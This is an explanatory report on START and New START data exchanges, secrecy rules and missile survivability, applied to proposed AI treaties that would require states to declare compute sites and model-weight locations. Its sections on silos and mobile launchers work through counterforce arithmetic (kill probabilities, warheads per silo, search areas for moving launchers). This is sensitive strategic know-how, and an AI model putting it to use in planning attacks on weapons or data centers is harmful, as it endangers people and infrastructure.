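# Declaring Strategic Sites: START Data Exchanges and the Locations of AI Data Centers and Model Weights

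## What does it mean to declare a strategic site?

In arms control, declaring a strategic site means telling a treaty partner that a facility exists, where it is and what it holds. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did this for their long-range nuclear forces. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, was in force from 1994 to 2009, and New START was in force from 2011 to February 2026. Both treaties capped the weapons each side could keep and depended on a data exchange, which required each side to give the other a list of the covered items, with their numbers, types and locations, and to keep it current. Some researchers now propose treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) that would include a similar list of data centers.

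Each country gave the other the coordinates of its silos, the underground tubes that house and launch many of its missiles, even though each kept its missiles to threaten the other and had weapons accurate enough to attack the other's missiles on the ground. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the two sides had to exchange START's database, including these locations, before they signed the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiators of New START, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that both countries had long been accustomed to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side". The two rivals felt safe enough to sign both START and New START on those terms.

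### Strategic forces and the first strike

New START limited three kinds of strategic force, which the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes in detail. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based on land, in silos or on mobile road or rail launchers. Missile submarines carry ballistic missiles and hide at sea while on patrol. Heavy bombers fly from air bases with nuclear bombs or cruise missiles.

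A location reveals more about some of these weapons than others. A silo cannot move, so anyone with its coordinates always knows where its missile is. The address of a submarine base or truck garrison shows where crews load and repair the weapons, which may be hundreds of miles away. The Soviet Union deployed missiles on trucks and trains in the 1980s, while the United States studied mobile launchers but never deployed them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States now has 400 deployed ICBMs with one warhead each, and submarine missiles that carry an average of four or five. Its bombers came off alert in 1992.

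Each side wanted its force to be able to survive a surprise attack, partly to avoid dangerous incentives in a crisis. A government that expects to lose most of its missiles in the first hour of a war has a motive to launch early, perhaps on a false alarm, and its rival has a motive to attack before it does. Both motives weaken if enough weapons will survive to strike back. Strategists call an attack on the other side's weapons, rather than its cities, a counterforce attack, and they call the ability to keep enough function after an attack survivability. A country with several hundred warheads could lose most of them and still do its attacker unbearable damage, so it can tolerate a rival who knows where some of its weapons are.

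### What a list adds to satellites

Each country monitors the other from outside its territory, mainly with its own satellites but also with radars and electronic listening posts. Arms controllers call these tools national technical means. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out that both countries would operate them with or without an agreement. They work well on large, fixed objects. The arms control specialist Edward Ifft, in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), considers them effective for monitoring silos, submarines and bombers.

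Before START, American analysts estimated Soviet missile production by watching the factories with satellites. According to the Congressional Research Service, these estimates were uncertain because satellites did not cover the factories at all times and, when traffic was heavy, analysts could not easily tell a vehicle with a missile inside from one without. The United States therefore did not know how many mobile missiles existed, and worried that the Soviet Union might have hidden some.

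A declaration helps because it can be shown to be false. A satellite picture of ten launchers at a base shows that at least ten were there at that moment, which breaks no rule. But once the owner has declared ten, an eleventh is evidence of a violation, even if it appears for a single afternoon. Inspectors could also check a missile's serial number against the list for that base, so an owner who mixed undeclared missiles in with declared ones risked exposure at every visit.

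Warheads are harder to monitor, since nobody can count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone from orbit. Ifft writes that the ability to monitor deployed warheads has been deteriorating without inspections, which stopped in 2020. Still, the US State Department judged that Russia may have exceeded New START's warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that this judgment came from national technical means alone. So a state can learn quite a lot from intelligence without a list or an inspector, though "may have exceeded" is a weaker finding than a count.

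The Congressional Research Service also distinguishes the facts a state needs to verify a limit from the broader set its intelligence services would like to have, a distinction that matters for any system modeled on START's data exchanges. Verifying a cap on launchers requires knowing their number and location, while planning an attack on them requires more detail, such as their exact position, construction, guard routines and links to command posts. At least in principle, a treaty can require the information needed for verification and leave out the additional detail needed for an attack.

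### Compute sites and model weights

An AI treaty would apply these procedures to different objects. Developers train the most capable AI models on training clusters, which are groups of thousands of specialized chips wired together to work on a single computation. A cluster sits in a data center, a building or campus that supplies the chips with electricity, cooling and network connections. A data center with enough AI chips to fall under a treaty's rules is a compute site. Compute sites are the closest equivalent in AI to missile bases because they are large, expensive and fixed in place. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their draft treaty on these features in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that verification is practical because the chips are costly and specialized and frontier work needs thousands of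 them.

A single cluster can occupy more than one building, however. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. They call this assumption pessimistic, and they chose it so that their conclusions would hold even if conditions are bad for verifiers. If it is right, a treaty would have to cover small sites as well as giant ones, and a rival is least likely to know about the small ones.

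Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Scher and colleagues put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. At two bytes per number, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

Weights can also be in many places at once. A developer with customers on several continents loads the same weights onto machines in many data centers and keeps backups, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A missile is in one place at a time, so an entry that lists one missile at two bases must be a mistake or a lie, while an entry that lists the same weights at a dozen sites could be accurate. A missile's serial number marks one object, but any identifier computed from the weights is the same for every copy, so it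 can be used to identify which model a file contains but not to count the copies. Even an honest state may therefore be unable to give a complete answer if it has to declare "where the model is."

### Theft, sabotage and added risk

If a rival learns where AI systems are located, their owners face two risks, theft and sabotage. Theft means copying model weights or related secrets without permission. The owner keeps the original and may not discover the theft for a long time. START posed no similar risk, because learning the location of an American silo did not give the Soviet Union a missile. Sabotage means damaging or disrupting a site, physically or digitally, so that it stops working as intended. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating acts of sabotage, from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centers or AI chip supply chains.

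Keeping extra copies of the weights in other places lets a model survive the sabotage of one building, but it also gives thieves more copies to steal. Chips can't be backed up this way. A state that loses a large data center keeps its models if it stored the weights elsewhere, but it loses the means to run them at scale or to train new ones. The danger of declaring a site therefore depends on whether the threat is theft or sabotage, and on whether the site holds weights, chips, or both.

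It would also blur a matter of baselines. A compute site is in some danger whether or not its owner declares it, and a treaty is answerable only for the difference. Added risk is the increase in risk caused by the declaration itself, over what a rival could do with what it already knows. Let *K* stand for the rival's existing knowledge, *D* for the contents of the declaration, and *R* for the risk to the site given what the rival knows. Then:

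added risk = *R*(*K* and *D*) − *R*(*K*)

In a hypothetical example, a famous data center campus might face a 5% risk of a successful attack in some future crisis, with a rival that has known its coordinates for years. Declaring those coordinates would leave the risk at 5%. A small, unknown site might face a 0.1% risk that rises to 3% once it is declared. The small site would still be safer than the campus, but all of the risk added by the treaty, 2.9 percentage points, would come from declaring the small site.

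*K* also differs between attackers. A superpower with its own satellites may learn nothing from a list that would be very useful to a smaller state or a criminal group. The secrecy rules in the nuclear treaties took this into account. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* forbids a party to publish the coordinates it has received from the other. *Where is the New START data* (2011), a complaint about how little the two governments were publishing, records that New START also kept coordinates out of any public release.

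A state has to weigh the added risk against what the treaty gives it in return. It might accept a fair amount of risk for a reliable view of its rival's projects, or refuse a small amount if it expects the rival to cheat. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman named this problem the transparency-security trade-off, because information that proves compliance can also help an attacker. Harack and colleagues call it the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own draft, but still favor it.

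### Three views of an AI declaration

No AI treaty obliges states to declare sites; there are only proposals. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs is missing. Uppsala University (2026) published a plan for an inspection body under "a future AI treaty", modeled on the organization that polices the ban on chemical weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses physical inspections in which international inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, chiefly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* explicitly compares decommissioning a data center to decommissioning nuclear weapons under START. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only on other matters. In September 2026 they settled on a channel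 for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

On what a list of compute sites would do to the states that supplied it, there are three main views.

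One risk of declaring sites is that an adversary can use the list to choose targets. According to the treaty analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, START generally rounded coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, or about a nautical mile, because Soviet negotiators feared that precise missile coordinates would have military value.

Another view is that a declaration adds little, because large sites are visible anyway. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, says in its notes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are, since the biggest can be identified by their physical footprint and power draw.

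The last idea is that known and vulnerable sites are useful because they make cheating punishable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that rival projects to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other, so that a state that bids for dominance can expect sabotage.

The target-list view and the visible-anyway view disagree about a factual question, how much the rival already knows, and each could be right about different sites. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with the target-list view about values. They accept that an exposed site is easier to attack but consider this an advantage, whereas the parties to START tried to ensure that their forces would survive. Their argument applies far better to sabotage than to theft, since a state can carry on as before after a rival copies its weights. They do remark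 that a state with a weak AI program might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models, in which case even the possibility of theft would be stabilizing.

*If Anyone Builds It* holds both that large data centers are visible anyway and that declaring them makes punishment easier, two views that are harder to reconcile than they look. It argues that gathering chips into declared facilities would make the chips easier to destroy if a party persisted in violating the treaty. But if a rival already knows where the large data centers are, listing them doesn't make punishment easier. Moving chips from small, scattered sites into fewer and larger ones, as the plan also proposes, would make it easier, but the risks of moving the chips are separate from those of declaring their locations.

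## What did START and New START make the parties disclose?

The openness that Gottemoeller describes was fairly new when the two countries signed START in 1991. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, Soviet negotiators would not supply figures for their own forces, and both delegations used American estimates instead. The Soviet Union relented in SALT II, signed in 1979, which came with an agreed count of each side's launchers and bombers by category but not their locations. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles, and its data memorandum listed the bases and depots that held them, with coordinates. Both sides had to destroy those missiles within three years, so their locations would soon be of little use to an attacker, but under START each side disclosed the locations of weapons it meant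 to keep.

### START's memorandum, diagrams and notices

START's database was a Memorandum of Understanding that formed part of the treaty. One of its annexes, which the US State Department has published, required the parties to round coordinates to the nearest minute. Rounding can misplace a silo by up to half a minute in both latitude and longitude. At 48 degrees north, roughly the latitude of the Montana missile fields, half a minute is about 930 meters north to south and 620 meters east to west. A silo there therefore lay within about 1.1 kilometers of its declared position.

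The same rounding applied to launch control centers, the posts from which crews fire the missiles. For other sites, the owner had to add seconds to the coordinates if two places of the same type lay within a minute of each other. A party that could not tell two declared locations apart could also ask for clarification, and the owner then had 15 days to describe the difference or supply more precise coordinates.

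Each side also had to provide site diagrams, which were scale maps of individual facilities. They showed the boundary, the road and rail entrances, and every building that held declared weapons or was large enough to hold them, unless its doors were too small for one to fit through. For underground structures, they had to show the entrance and outline. Diagrams of entire missile bases were simpler but showed each silo's position. If a missile field 200 kilometers across were drawn on the smallest page the rules allowed, each millimeter would represent about 0.9 kilometers, so the diagram would be hardly more precise than the rounded coordinates.

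These site diagrams were due within 30 days of signature. START entered into force in December 1994, more than three years after signing, so each side had to hand over its diagrams before the other had to cut any weapons.

After that, notices kept the data current. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, each party had to resend the database every six months and report any change within five days. A five-day notice gave the number and type of the items, the date, and the coordinates of whatever the change concerned, including each silo and launch control center. When a party began to dig a new silo, it had five days to report the coordinates and the type of missile the silo would hold, so the other side knew about the silo while it was still being dug. If a party lost a missile in an accident, it had to report roughly where and when. By February 1 of each year,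 it had to announce how many weapons of each type it planned to have at the end of December.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, an official commentary on these rules, explains that the notices were meant to help each side understand activities that its satellites detected. If a satellite photographed a crane over a silo, the notice would show whether the crew was replacing a missile or dismantling the silo. The commentary adds that the six-monthly updates did not contain coordinates, which the parties could send and handle separately. This probably made the rest of the data easier to circulate, since the coordinates were the most sensitive part.

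### New START's database

New START kept this system but simplified it. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, the parties had to exchange site diagrams within 45 days of signature, by May 23, 2010. The Senate did not approve the treaty until that December, by 71 votes to 26. If the vote had failed, each party would have kept the other's diagrams.

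The database was due in March 2011, 45 days after New START entered into force. It covered missiles, launchers, bombers and their facilities, the technical characteristics of each missile type, and the number of warheads on deployed missiles. The parties had to provide photographs only of weapon types they had not already photographed under START. They had to list the names and coordinates of all these facilities, even those closed to inspectors. A row of dashes in a field meant that the party had no such item, while a row of asterisks meant that the information existed and would follow. Accepting the other side's data did not mean agreeing that it was correct.

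New START required more disclosure than START in two areas. START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and counted every missile of that type as carrying that number, even if some carried fewer. New START counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile, so its totals showed how heavily a country had loaded its missiles. New START also expanded the use of unique identifiers, which are serial numbers that the owner applies to a weapon and may not change afterward. START had required them only for mobile ICBMs, but New START required them for every ICBM, submarine missile and heavy bomber. The United States planned to use tail numbers as the identifiers for its bombers. If a canister or silo hid the number on a missile, the owner had to repeat it somewhere inspectors could read it.

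The parties sent the notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, government offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange messages in fixed formats. Each format set which fields the sender had to complete, which kept the notices short and comparable. START's formats were numbered up to 153. New START had about forty, including one for free text.

### One missile from factory to removal

The table shows the notices New START required over the life of a single weapon, a hypothetical Russian RS-24. The RS-24 is a solid-fueled ICBM that Russia carries on trucks.

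| What happens to the missile | When Russia must notify | What the United States learns |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the factory | At least 48 hours before | Type, identifier, exit date, and the factory's name and coordinates |
| It moves to a base or depot | Within five days of each change | The sites it left and reached, their coordinates, and the dates |
| Crews load it onto a launcher | Within five days | Missile and launcher now count as deployed, and where |
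| It remains in service | Every six months | Its place in the updated database, and current warhead numbers |
| Crews unload it for maintenance | Within five days | Missile and launcher no longer count as deployed |
| Russia decides to destroy it | Before work starts | Identifier, place, method and planned start date |
| The work begins | On starting | Actual start date and procedure |
| The work ends | On completion | Completion date and, where applicable, where to view the remains |

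Russia gave notice before a missile left the factory so that American satellites had a chance to watch it leave. With the date and serial number, analysts no longer had to guess which vehicles held missiles, as they had before START. At the end of the missile's life, satellites or inspectors could check the remains. Russia could also remove the missile from the list by launching it, but had to give advance notice of the launch date, the launch area and the area where the warheads would land.

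Between data exchanges, most notices arrive after the event. A missile may spend up to 30 days in transit between two declared sites, and its owner reports where it left and where it arrived but not the route. A short trip could be over before the first notice was due. These notices help the other party check that the totals are consistent, because a missile that appears at one base must have left somewhere else, but they are much less useful for finding where a missile is now.

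The record also does not show how many warheads this missile carries. Russia had to update warhead figures only every six months, though it reported other changes within five days. To learn how many warheads a given missile carried, the United States had to send inspectors and choose that missile for examination.

### Based and located

Many entries in the New START database record both where a weapon is "based" and where it is "located." According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a weapon is based at the permanent facility that supports its daily operations and located wherever it currently is. A bomber that flies to another airfield for a week is still based at its home field, and the database can list it under both. Only the home entry counts toward the treaty's limits, so the bomber is not counted twice.

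The distinction let the parties keep an exact count without reporting every movement. A party had to announce a bomber's visit only if it lasted more than 24 hours, and for a visit abroad the notice named only a region, such as Oceania. A submarine in a shipyard for an overhaul stayed on the list of its home base. The parties chose to reveal less about these submarines because they did not think they could protect sensitive equipment from inspectors in a shipyard, and they judged that satellites could generally monitor submarines well enough.

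The rules were tighter for weapons in storage. Article IV of New START, formally titled the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, allowed non-deployed missiles only at listed kinds of facility, such as depots, repair plants and test ranges, or in transit between them. If a satellite found a spare missile in an unlisted warehouse, the location alone would be evidence of a violation. Deployed mobile launchers had to have a declared base but could leave it for the field, which helped them survive an attack.

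### Who could publish the data

All of this information went to the other government, and both treaties restricted what either government could tell the public. New START's rules are in Article VII, paragraphs 5 to 7, of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Each party may publish data about its own forces, but it needs agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled questions about the treaty, to publish what it has learned about the other's. Either party may publish the overall totals of deployed missiles and bombers, of warheads, and of launchers without that agreement. Coordinates, unique identifiers, site diagrams and maps of the waters around submarine bases must stay secret unless both sides agree to release them.

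New START is not clear on whether a party could have published its own coordinates. One paragraph lets a party release data on its own weapons, but the next bans the release of coordinates, with no exception for a party's own. START was clearer because its ban exempted the party that had supplied the information.

START also had looser rules for releasing everything else. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* (2002) contains release rules that the parties agreed in May 1994, which sort notices by sensitivity. Either party could publish most notices three months after the activity ended, including the six-monthly database and notices about opening new facilities, digging new silos and destroying old weapons. The same delay applied to notices about moving mobile missiles, or about exercises in which those missiles dispersed from their bases, but the sender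 could block their publication indefinitely. Some notices stayed secret permanently, including reports of accidents and the identifiers of mobile missiles. No party could ever publish another's coordinates from any notice.

Outsiders could therefore read a base-by-base account of the Soviet and later Russian force under START, a few months late and without coordinates. Under New START, they could see only the totals and whatever each government chose to reveal about itself. This reduction led to the 2011 complaint, mentioned in the first section, that the two governments were publishing too little.

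These rules protected sites from third parties by restricting public release of the coordinates, but nothing in them prevented the treaty partner from passing the coordinates to its own war planners. A state that declared a silo therefore had to assume that those planners would read the declaration.

### Suspension, expiry and the data that remains

In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice but had no procedure for suspension, and the United States rejected the move as legally invalid. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's history of the agreement, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, Russia pledged to keep announcing its missile test launches. It said it would return to full participation only if the United States made efforts at "general de-escalation."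 Secretary of State Antony Blinken urged his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, to resume participation when they met in New Delhi on March 2.

When that failed, the United States withheld its own six-monthly data update that spring, and from June 1 it also withheld notices about the status and location of its missiles and launchers. It described these steps as countermeasures that it could reverse if Russia returned to compliance.

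New START could be extended by no more than five years, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the two governments agreed to the full five in 2021, two days before the original term ended. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include data exchanges or inspections. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and as of late 2026 no successor has restored the duty to exchange data. A separate 1988 agreement, which did not depend on New START, requires advance notice of missile launches.

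After the treaty ended, each side could keep the data it had received. Article VII does not require either side to return or destroy data, and such a requirement would have had little effect because neither government could check that the other had kept no copies. Even while the treaty was in force, a closed facility stayed in the database as a formerly declared site, and inspectors could still visit it.

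A silo's coordinates stay correct for as long as the silo exists, and American ICBMs still sit in silos built in the 1960s. But a record that a certain missile is in a certain depot becomes unreliable once the owner can move the missile without reporting it. American knowledge of individual Russian missiles has therefore become less reliable since 2023, while the coordinates of Russia's older silos are still accurate.

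The secrecy rules may no longer bind the parties, even if the coordinates are still accurate. Under international law, the end of a treaty generally releases the parties from its obligations unless they have agreed otherwise, and Article VII has no clause that extends the ban on publication past expiry. Each government still has a reason not to publish the other's coordinates, because the other holds its coordinates too, but it no longer clearly has a legal duty to keep them secret.

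A country cannot take back a location it has disclosed, so most of the added risk comes with the first declaration. In the formula from the first section, START's data became part of *K*, the rival's existing knowledge, as soon as it arrived. When the United States declared its silos again under New START in 2011, Moscow had held their coordinates for about twenty years, so the second declaration added almost no risk. An AI treaty would have no earlier exchange behind it, so the first list would carry all the added risk for any compute site that a rival had not already found. If the treaty copied the START timetable for site diagrams, the parties would exchange part of that information before either had ratified.

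## How did missiles stay survivable when their bases were known?

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) describe three ways to protect nuclear weapons and argue that all three are getting weaker. Hardening means building a site to withstand attack. Concealment includes movement as well as camouflage. Redundancy means having more weapons, of more kinds and at more bases, than an attacker can destroy. An owner who declares a fixed site gives up its concealment and has to rely on hardening and redundancy, but one who declares a truck garrison or a home port gives up much less.

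### Silos

Declaring a silo's location revealed little, because silo construction is hard to hide, as Lieber and Press point out. The treaties did not require either side to disclose the strength of its silos, which mattered more than their location.

Engineers express hardness as the blast pressure a silo can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for the chance that a single warhead destroys its target:

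kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / aiming error)²)

The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. The aiming error, which specialists call the circular error probable, is the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. If the two are equal, half of the warheads land close enough and the kill probability is 50%. If the lethal radius is twice the aiming error, the silo's chance of surviving is one half to the fourth power, or about 6%, so the kill probability rises to about 94%. An attacker can also fire twice. If two independent shots each have a 50% kill probability, there is a 25% chance that both fail, so together they destroy the silo 75% of the time.

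Hardening a silo shrinks the distance from which an explosion can destroy it. With the blast formula that Snyder uses, a one-megaton explosion destroys a 300 psi silo from about 720 meters away but a 2,000 psi silo from about 370 meters. For a missile with an aiming error of 400 meters, the chance of destroying the silo falls from about 90% to 45% with the extra hardening. Leitenberg (2026) compares the same two levels of hardness and goes further, concluding that a moderately accurate missile probably loses its counterforce capability altogether.

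The attacker can respond with a bigger warhead or a more accurate missile, and accuracy helps far more. If a warhead has a 50% chance of destroying its target, doubling its explosive yield raises that chance to about 67%, while halving the aiming error raises it to 94%.

START rounded the coordinates it declared, so a silo in Montana could lie anywhere within a rectangle about 1.9 kilometers by 1.2 kilometers around its declared position. A one-megaton warhead that landed exactly on the declared point would destroy a silo hardened to 2,000 psi only about one time in five. Rounding therefore protected silos fairly well against a state that had only the declared coordinates, but much less against one with good satellite pictures.

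The large number of silos protected the force as a whole. If an attacker fires one warhead, with an 80% chance of success, at each of 400 silos, about 80 missiles survive. Two warheads per silo reduce the survivors to about 16 but use 800 warheads, more than half of the 1,550 that New START allowed. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses about two warheads for every one it destroys. Silos that held missiles with many warheads were more attractive targets. The Soviet Union had 308 heavy missiles that START counted as carrying ten warheads each, so 616 attacking warheads might have destroyed 3,080. START cut the number of these missiles to 154.

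This arithmetic leaves out several things that make a real attack less predictable. A flaw in the guidance system could make both warheads miss in the same direction, so the shots would not be independent. The first explosion can also destroy or deflect the second warhead, which planners call fratricide, and its dust can endanger incoming warheads for about 20 minutes. The pressure needed to destroy a silo also varies with the soil, the groundwater and the duration of the blast. Snyder explains that a large explosion sustains its pressure for longer than a small one, so it may destroy a silo that would survive the same peak pressure from the small one.

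American analysts argued about these uncertainties for years. In 1976 Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first SALT agreement, used similar formulas to project that a Soviet first strike could destroy the American silos. Snyder reports that Nitze left out important factors, and that the Soviet missiles later proved less capable than Americans had feared. Bennett (1980), in *How to Assess the Survivability of U.S. ICBMs*, concluded that any attack on the American ICBMs would be very risky for the Soviet Union, and Scientific American's *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* called their vulnerability exaggerated. A later physics article, *ICBM vulnerability*, predicted that the American ICBMs would "certainly be vulnerable" by the mid-1990s.

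START entered into force at the end of 1994, just when that prediction was supposed to come true. According to Snyder, the United States had mostly settled the argument by doing nothing, partly because losing the silos would not have meant losing the whole arsenal. It could declare sites that might not survive an attack because it had other weapons that probably would.

### Mobile launchers

By the summer of 1990, according to the physicist Hobson, the Soviet Union had deployed 200 single-warhead missiles on trucks and 27 ten-warhead missiles on trains. START's negotiators had to make these weapons countable without making them easy to find.

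Article VI of the US Department of State's *START Treaty* set two boundaries for truck-mounted launchers. Each launcher was based in a restricted area of at most five square kilometers, which could hold up to ten launchers. This area lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, slightly smaller than England. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, crews could drive around the deployment area for training, maintenance or testing without giving notice if they returned to the same restricted area. They could leave the deployment area only to move to another declared facility or during an operational dispersal, a wartime or crisis measure described below. The treaty set no geographical limit on routine trips by train, but no more than half of the rail launchers could be out on such trips at once.

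A satellite could check the count only if the launchers were in view, so a party could request an open display of trucks, trains or bombers up to seven times a year. For trucks, the owner had to open the garage roofs in the chosen restricted areas within 12 hours and bring the launchers at least halfway out. The display ended 18 hours after the request. A single request could cover at most a tenth of the truck force, all at one base, and launchers already in the field did not have to return. These limits let the other side check a sample of the force without seeing all of it at once.

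START also allowed two kinds of dispersal. Exercise dispersals could last up to 30 days and happen no more than twice in two calendar years. During one, the other side could not inspect the bases involved or ask for displays there. Operational dispersals were unlimited in number, length and size. The owner announced the start and could then suspend inspections, displays and nearly all notices until the dispersal ended. The owner could therefore stop reporting where its launchers were during a crisis, when a rival would most want to know.

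Crews needed that right because a launcher in its garrison is an easy target. A restricted area could be no larger than five square kilometers, which made the launchers easier to count but also kept them close together. If one nuclear explosion destroys any launcher within three kilometers, it covers about 28 square kilometers, so a single warhead could destroy all ten launchers in a compact garrison.

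Once a launcher leaves its base, the area it could be in grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw it. The table assumes that the launcher can travel at 30 kilometers per hour in any direction, with the same three-kilometer radius of destruction.

| Time since last sighting | Distance traveled | Area to search | Area divided by that of one explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 sq km | 3 |
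| 30 minutes | 15 km | 710 sq km | 25 |
| 1 hour | 30 km | 2,800 sq km | 100 |
| 2 hours | 60 km | 11,300 sq km | 400 |

Once a launcher has been moving for two hours, an attacker that knows only its starting point would need at least 400 warheads to cover the whole area it could have reached. In practice the attacker would need more, because the circles destroyed by each warhead must overlap to leave no gaps.

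An attacker would need fewer warheads than this because missile trucks depend on roads. The trucks are too heavy for most open country, and they may also have to avoid weak bridges and low tunnels. If the area contains 1,000 kilometers of suitable road, and each explosion covers a six-kilometer stretch, about 170 warheads would be enough. An attacker that had mapped the best hiding places could use fewer. Lieber and Press describe this problem for China, which appears to plan to move its mobile missiles from their garrisons to remote protective sites in a crisis. The missiles would be vulnerable on the way, and also at the sites if an attacker had already identified them.

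New START kept the declared bases but dropped START's limits on where deployed launchers could go. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, mobile missiles are "considered survivable when deployed in the field and therefore stabilizing," and the treaty let them operate there without hindrance. The United States, which had no mobile missiles, accepted a rule that made Russia's harder for American forces to destroy. This makes sense if the main danger is that the Russian government would launch its missiles early for fear of losing them.

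### Submarines and bombers

Both treaties listed missile submarines by their home port, and neither required a party to declare where they patrolled. A submarine in port is about as exposed as a building, but at sea it can move in any direction without roads. After a day at 10 kilometers per hour, it could be anywhere within 240 kilometers of its starting point, an area of about 90,000 square kilometers off a straight coast. Deep water hides it from satellites that can photograph a truck.

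START removed one possible source of protection for missile submarines by banning underground facilities that they could enter. The Soviet Union had at one time been building three. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains that the ban was meant to help verification, because crews could have used such tunnels to get around warhead inspections. A tunnel would presumably also have sheltered a submarine from attack, so the parties gave up some survivability in port to make the warhead count more reliable.

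A hidden patrol area does not guarantee a submarine's safety. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief by Lieber and Press. Knowing the home port may help a rival detect a submarine as it leaves, but submarine bases are large and easy to see from orbit, so declaring their locations can have added little to that danger.

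Bombers depend on warning to survive an attack. They are easy to destroy on the ground, as Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 showed, and their bases need long runways that nobody can hide. With enough warning, crews can take off before the warheads arrive. In a crisis, an air force can also scatter its bombers among other airfields or keep some in the air. START let bombers join operational dispersals, so their owner could stop reporting their movements too.

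Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so the bombers are more vulnerable to a surprise attack in peacetime than to an attack after weeks of rising tension. The US analysis of New START still calls bombers stabilizing, though not for the reason it gives for mobile missiles. Bombers fly too slowly to serve as first-strike weapons, so they give a rival less cause for alarm and can count as stabilizing even if they might not survive a surprise attack.

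### What the parties could conceal

A treaty that relies on satellites for verification must limit concealment. Article X of New START, which closely followed Article IX of START, banned the parties from interfering with each other's satellites, for example by blinding or jamming them. It also banned concealment that impeded verification. At test ranges, a party could not hide its missiles, its launchers, or which missile belonged with which launcher.

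The ban did not apply to environmental shelters, which protect weapons and equipment from the weather, or to "cover or concealment practices" at ICBM bases. Banning these would have disrupted normal operations, according to the US analysis. START's exception for concealment explicitly extended to deployment areas, so a crew on a forest road could put a camouflage net over its truck. New START mentioned only ICBM bases and set no outer boundary for them, so it is unclear how far from the garrison the exception reached.

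An owner could therefore hide a particular truck but could not keep the other side from checking how many it had by hiding them. This worked because a count stays useful longer than a location does. An inspector's count of the launchers at a base in March is still useful evidence about the treaty limit in April, when a truck's March location would be of little use for targeting it.

### Are hardening and concealment losing their value?

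START's negotiators worked with the missiles and sensors of the 1980s, and both have since improved. Lieber and Press calculate that in 1985 a warhead from the best American ICBM had about a 54% chance of destroying a 3,000 psi silo. By 2017, better guidance on the same type of missile had raised that to over 74%. For submarine missiles, the chance rose from 9% to 80%, partly because the newer missile could carry a larger warhead. That made them more effective against silos than the ICBM, and Lieber and Press's policy brief gives an even higher recent figure for submarine warheads, about 90%.

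Greater accuracy also reduces the problem of fratricide. In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) summarizes their argument that nearly all the remaining failures come from missiles that malfunction rather than from warheads that explode in the wrong place. An attacker can then assign each silo a second warhead to replace a first that never arrives.

Conventional weapons can now threaten silos too. Snyder calculates that long-range American cruise missiles with conventional explosives, if they reached a silo, would typically have well over a 90% chance of destroying it. Their aiming error is about three meters, and they explode underground, where the shock passes directly into the surrounding earth. Russia has asked since 2011 for any future nuclear treaty to include such weapons. They fly more slowly than ballistic missiles, which could give a silo's owner more time to react if it detects them,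 but they also let an attacker threaten silos without using a nuclear weapon first.

Lieber and Press argue that concealment is also becoming less reliable, because radar satellites, drones and ground sensors can watch more of a rival's territory, more often, and computers can process the results quickly enough to be useful in an attack. They consider concealment especially risky because it can fail all at once. If a rival learned to track mobile launchers, the whole force might become vulnerable, and its owner might not know.

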